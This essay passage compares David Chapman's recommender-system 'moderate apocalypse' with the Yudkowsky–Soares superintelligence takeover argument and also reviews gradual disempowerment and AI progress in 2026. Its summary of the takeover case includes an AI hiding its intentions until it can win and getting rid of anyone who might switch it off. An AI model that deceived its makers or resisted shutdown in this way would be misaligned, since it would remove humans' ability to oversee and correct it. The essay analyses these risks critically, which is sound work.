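Chapman's defenders could answer every disappointing experiment by saying that the effect is on society as a whole, and then no result could ever count against him. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what they expect to happen across a whole society. They might predict that hostility and institutional failure will rise faster in places where engagement ranking arrives earlier or reaches more people. If places with little ranking did just as badly, that would be evidence against the thesis.

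Existing comparisons between countries don't fit well with a simple version of the claim that recommender systems divide societies. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured affective polarization in twelve rich democracies over about four decades. It rose most in the United States and fell in six of the others, although people in all twelve use social media. Ranking evidently doesn't divide every country that adopts it, but it may still worsen polarization in countries that are already dividing for other reasons.

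Experiments on individuals don't show whether politicians and journalists become more combative when a platform starts to reward it, but researchers could test this too. If this doesn't happen, there is much less reason to think that a large hidden effect exists. The best test would be to change the ranking for whole towns or regions chosen at random and compare how well their schools, councils and health departments perform over several years. Outside researchers can alter a volunteer's feed with a browser extension, but only the companies can change what a whole region sees.

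## How does this differ from a superintelligence takeover?

The better-known AI catastrophe, in which a machine far cleverer than people takes control of the world, is even harder to test. Researchers can hide angry posts from half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves, but they can't run a similar experiment on a takeover. The case for expecting one therefore rests on argument. The best-known version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case more briefly.

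### The takeover argument

The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop at human ability. MIRI's researchers point out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. They also cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed every human player of the board game Go after three days of training, without seeing any human games.

The second premise is that such an AI would pursue long-term goals. MIRI counts any system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, so the AI wouldn't need feelings or desires like ours. The chess program Stockfish does this within a game, switching to another plan when its opponent blocks one. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, which takes the same persistence.

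Third, the AI would have the wrong goals. Engineers train a modern AI until its outputs look right. They don't write its goals, and they can't check what it has learned to pursue. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) relays the book's comparison with evolution. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and so gave people a taste for sweetness. Once people had the technology, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise end up pursuing something that merely accompanied approval during training.

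Fourth, an AI pursuing almost any goal of that kind would destroy humanity, probably as a side effect. People clear orangutans' habitat because they want the land, not out of ill will. An AI would also have a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off or build a rival.

The last premise is that the superintelligence would win. MIRI's researchers imagine it as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than normal, or about two hundred years of thought every week. They accept that having to run experiments would slow it down. They also expect it to hide its intentions until it could win, so its makers would get no second chance to train it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even many copies of an AI about as clever as a human genius could defeat us.

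MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. For the five premises to have a combined probability of 90%, each would need a probability of about 98%, assuming the earlier ones are true, which is high for claims about a machine nobody has built.

In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review for The Argument, Kelsey Piper says the book barely defends two more premises. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Piper agrees that a superintelligence with its own plans could kill everyone, and she compares human schemes for containing one to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. She finished the book still unsure whether developers could shape an AI's goals.

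### The two catastrophes compared

| | Takeover | Chapman's moderate apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Outplanning and outinventing humanity | Predicting what people will respond to |
| Goals | Long-term goals that nobody intended | Whatever a company trains the system to increase |
| Speed | Possibly months once the AI acts | Probably years |
| Role of humans | They build the AI and then get in its way | They write, share, govern and fight throughout |
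| Worst outcome | Extinction | Usually genocide, dictatorship or world war |
| Warning signs | Perhaps no clear ones | Visible now, but with disputed causes |
| Main remedy | A worldwide ban on building superintelligence | Less surveillance, less reliance on machine learning, and resistance to artificial ideologies |

If one premise of the takeover argument is false, its conclusion doesn't follow, whereas Chapman's chain of events could stop halfway and still leave a country with institutions that barely work.

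A moderate apocalypse might also be the strongest warning people ever get of a superintelligence takeover. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt at takeover, so any AI disaster that people survived and learned from would almost certainly come "from a much dumber AI". They doubt that people would use such a warning well, since governments didn't ban the riskiest research on viruses even though many experts thought that covid might have come from a laboratory.

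Chapman's mechanism adds another reason for doubt, because a disaster that destroyed people's ability to agree on facts would also damage the governments that had to negotiate a ban. So even someone who worries only about superintelligence has a reason to care about recommender systems.

The remedies for the two risks overlap less than the risks themselves. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI and suggests it could also help with smaller accidents, such as bots flooding the internet with misinformation during a public health emergency. But a ban on building superintelligence would leave today's feeds running. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about hypothetical future systems rather than today's. Ending digital surveillance would do little to stop a laboratory from training a superintelligence.

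### Does the danger depend on agency?

Chapman thinks agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, is too vague a notion to separate dangerous AI from safe AI. As Fluidity summarises his view, the risk seems to remain even without "real" agency. This is his answer to the many people who dismiss AI risk because they think machines can't have real goals or intentions.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this, since their argument is about behaviour, and Stockfish needs no inner life to win at chess. But vagueness is a problem for them too. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, linked in the notes on one of Chapman's chapters, argues that "goal-directed" can mean several things, from a loose tendency to get things done to the relentless pursuit of one outcome. Commercial pressure might produce only the milder kind, which might not be enough for a takeover.

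Still, a vague distinction can be useful. Suppose a government orders a video site to remove the 500 accounts that start the most quarrels. The site's recommender system keeps making predictions about the remaining videos. A system that planned like Stockfish might open 500 replacement accounts or persuade the officials to withdraw the order. Both systems might have done the same harm up to then, but the order would work only against the first. The company might challenge the order in court, but governments have experience with legal challenges. Chapman is right that an AI can do great damage without humanlike agency. Agency matters more to whether people can stop the damage once they notice it.

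### Intelligence and power

Chapman also argues that people are wrong to fear intelligence itself. Superintelligence should scare us "only insofar as it grants superpowers", according to the summary in Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023). He complains that writers on AI risk rarely examine which powers it would grant or how.

Chapman disputes the common argument that something more intelligent than us would dominate us, as we dominate chimpanzees because we are more intelligent. For hundreds of thousands of years, he says, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a real difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution, and a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly did not contribute to the industrial revolution.

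This is a good objection to the idea that a clever enough machine would become all-powerful just by thinking. But if power comes from many minds building on one another's work, AI might be unusually good at acquiring it. An AI trained on human writing starts with thousands of years of accumulated culture, and thousands of copies of it could share each discovery almost at once. MIRI's minimum case is itself a nation of scientists rather than a lone genius.

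Chapman advises identifying specific, plausible powers and protecting against the harm each could do. For example, better computer security would make it harder for an AI, a criminal gang or a hostile army to seize a power grid. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can list everything a much more capable AI could do. In their book's illustrative story, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, and humanity then turns to the AI for cures. Closing that route would leave others, but each closed route raises the ability an AI would need, which has some value if AI improves gradually.

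Focusing on power also makes it less important who holds it. A company that decides what a billion people read has a great deal of power, and so would a dictator with an obedient AI. It matters more whether anything can check that power. Courts, rivals and users who lose interest can limit a company, at least for now, whereas the takeover argument is about a power that nothing could check.

### Infinite stakes

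Some people reason about AI as if the future could be infinitely good or infinitely bad. Chapman objects that such futures give no guidance for action, and the mathematics of expected value supports him. To find the expected value of an action, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If an action has any chance of an infinite gain and any chance of an infinite loss, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined and stays undefined even if the good outcome becomes more likely.

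A takeover could be the bigger concern even if its stakes are finite. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is a 1% chance of a takeover that kills all eight billion people and a 20% chance of a disaster that kills 70 million. The expected deaths are 80 million from the takeover and 14 million from the disaster, so the takeover would be the bigger concern despite being less likely.

Chapman's better reason for working on smaller disasters is that people might be able to prevent them. A programme that halved the risk of the disaster would save 7 million lives in expectation, while one that cut the risk of takeover by a thousandth would save only 80,000. So the choice depends on whether anyone can do much to prevent a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can, by stopping companies from building a superintelligence. Nobody needs to know how to make a superintelligence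 safe in order to ban it, but countries would have to account for every large data centre, much as they monitor nuclear material. Piper is not optimistic that the world would agree to this without proof that superintelligence is close and impossible to control. Chapman faces the same difficulty, since he too would shut AI down unless someone finds a safe path.

### What Chapman's early readers objected to

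One reviewer shared Chapman's doubts that an AI would rapidly improve itself and kill everybody with nanomachines, but thought he was too quick to dismiss alignment theory, the study of how to give AI the right goals, as abstract and implausible. The reviewer wrote that the dismissal might win over readers who distrust extreme pessimism, while making his account somewhat less accurate.

It is also odd that Chapman dismisses this theory, because his main example fits it so well. Alignment researchers distinguish between choosing the right goal for an AI (outer alignment) and getting the AI to adopt that goal (inner alignment). A company that wants satisfied customers, but trains its software to increase engagement and gets angry customers, has failed at outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem for superintelligence, because developers are so far from being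 able to give one any particular goal. On that view, a moderate apocalypse happens because a system does what its makers trained it to do, rather than because it fails to, as in a takeover.

Another reader flatly rejected Chapman's count of zero scenarios with good outcomes, partly because AI systems might naturally learn many of the concepts people use, which would make it easier to direct them toward human values. This is a reason to think a good outcome is possible, but it doesn't make one likely, and Chapman also asks for some confidence in the path to it. He does accept one good path himself, since he thinks narrow systems for technical tasks are probably safe and useful.

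Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Chapman about that. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* recommends narrowly focused AI as one way to speed up medical research while nobody builds a superintelligence. They disagree with him about the long run. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, whereas he suspects AI may be unnecessary for radical progress.

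### Positions between the two

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, that add up until they pass a critical threshold. Chapman's scenarios look accumulative, but he mostly writes about disasters from which humanity could recover, while Kasirzadeh explains how ordinary harms could end or permanently cripple humanity. Her account also makes his division between AI ethics and AI safety look less natural, because the harms that concern ethicists could be early stages of the catastrophe that concerns safety researchers.

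*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a route to catastrophe that requires more capable AI than Chapman's does but doesn't require AIs to conspire. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled those roles, they would need people less. A government funded by taxes on automated companies and protected by automated police could ignore a general strike. Even in a booming economy, people might understand their situation perfectly and be unable to change it, whereas in Chapman's scenario they still have the power to change course but no longer understand what is going on.

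*Slopworld 2035* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, is the scenario that best fits the word "moronic". It imagines people putting AI in charge of important things even though it remains mediocre, and the danger comes largely from AI doing its work badly. Better software would reduce that danger, but it might make things worse in Chapman's scenario, where recommender systems do their work well and cause harm because that work is holding attention.

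### Chapman's premises in 2026

Chapman published his book in 2023, when it was easier to treat superintelligence as a distant hypothetical. In *Gradient Dissent*, he called neural networks "unfixably unreliable" and inherently limited. In the main text, he suggested that AI might be unnecessary for faster technological progress, or even irrelevant to it, and said nobody had a good explanation of how AI would speed it up.

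Recent results in mathematics count against these premises. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

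AI has also improved outside mathematics. The independent evaluator METR measures the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to about seven working weeks. The trend may not last, but it's hard to reconcile with an inherent limit anywhere near AI's 2023 abilities.

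Chapman's complaint about unreliability has held up better. METR's measure is the length of task at which a system still fails half the time, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a bridge or an aircraft. But unreliability has limited usefulness less than he expected. If a computer can check a proof, it doesn't matter that the system proposed many bad ones first. Errors remain as dangerous as he thought where nobody can easily check the answer, as with a government's long-term economic policy.

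Chapman may still be right about much of science. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, but a new drug has to be tested in patients, and a cleverer chemist can't make those patients respond sooner. In medicine, removing the obstacles that people have put in the way of research could still matter more than adding intelligence.

All this weakens Chapman's case for setting superintelligence aside. He could no longer rely on the technology reaching its limits, and the claim that AI is irrelevant to scientific progress is false for at least one science. The progress is direct evidence for the first premise of the takeover argument, that AI won't stop at human ability. It may also support the second, because METR measures AI's ability to complete long tasks, which MIRI's researchers think takes the same persistence as pursuing goals. It doesn't show that an AI would have the wrong goals or that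 it would win. Some people still reject the first premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI.

A mindless catastrophe is still as possible as it was in 2023, because it never depended on AI being weak. A company could use a far more capable model to predict what holds people's attention, and this could set people against one another even if the model had no plans of its own. Better AI could also make Chapman's other fear more realistic. An official who let a chatbot decide policy in 2023 would have looked foolish, but deferring to a system that has solved problems no human could solve is much easier to justify, and the official may have no way to tell when the system is wrong.
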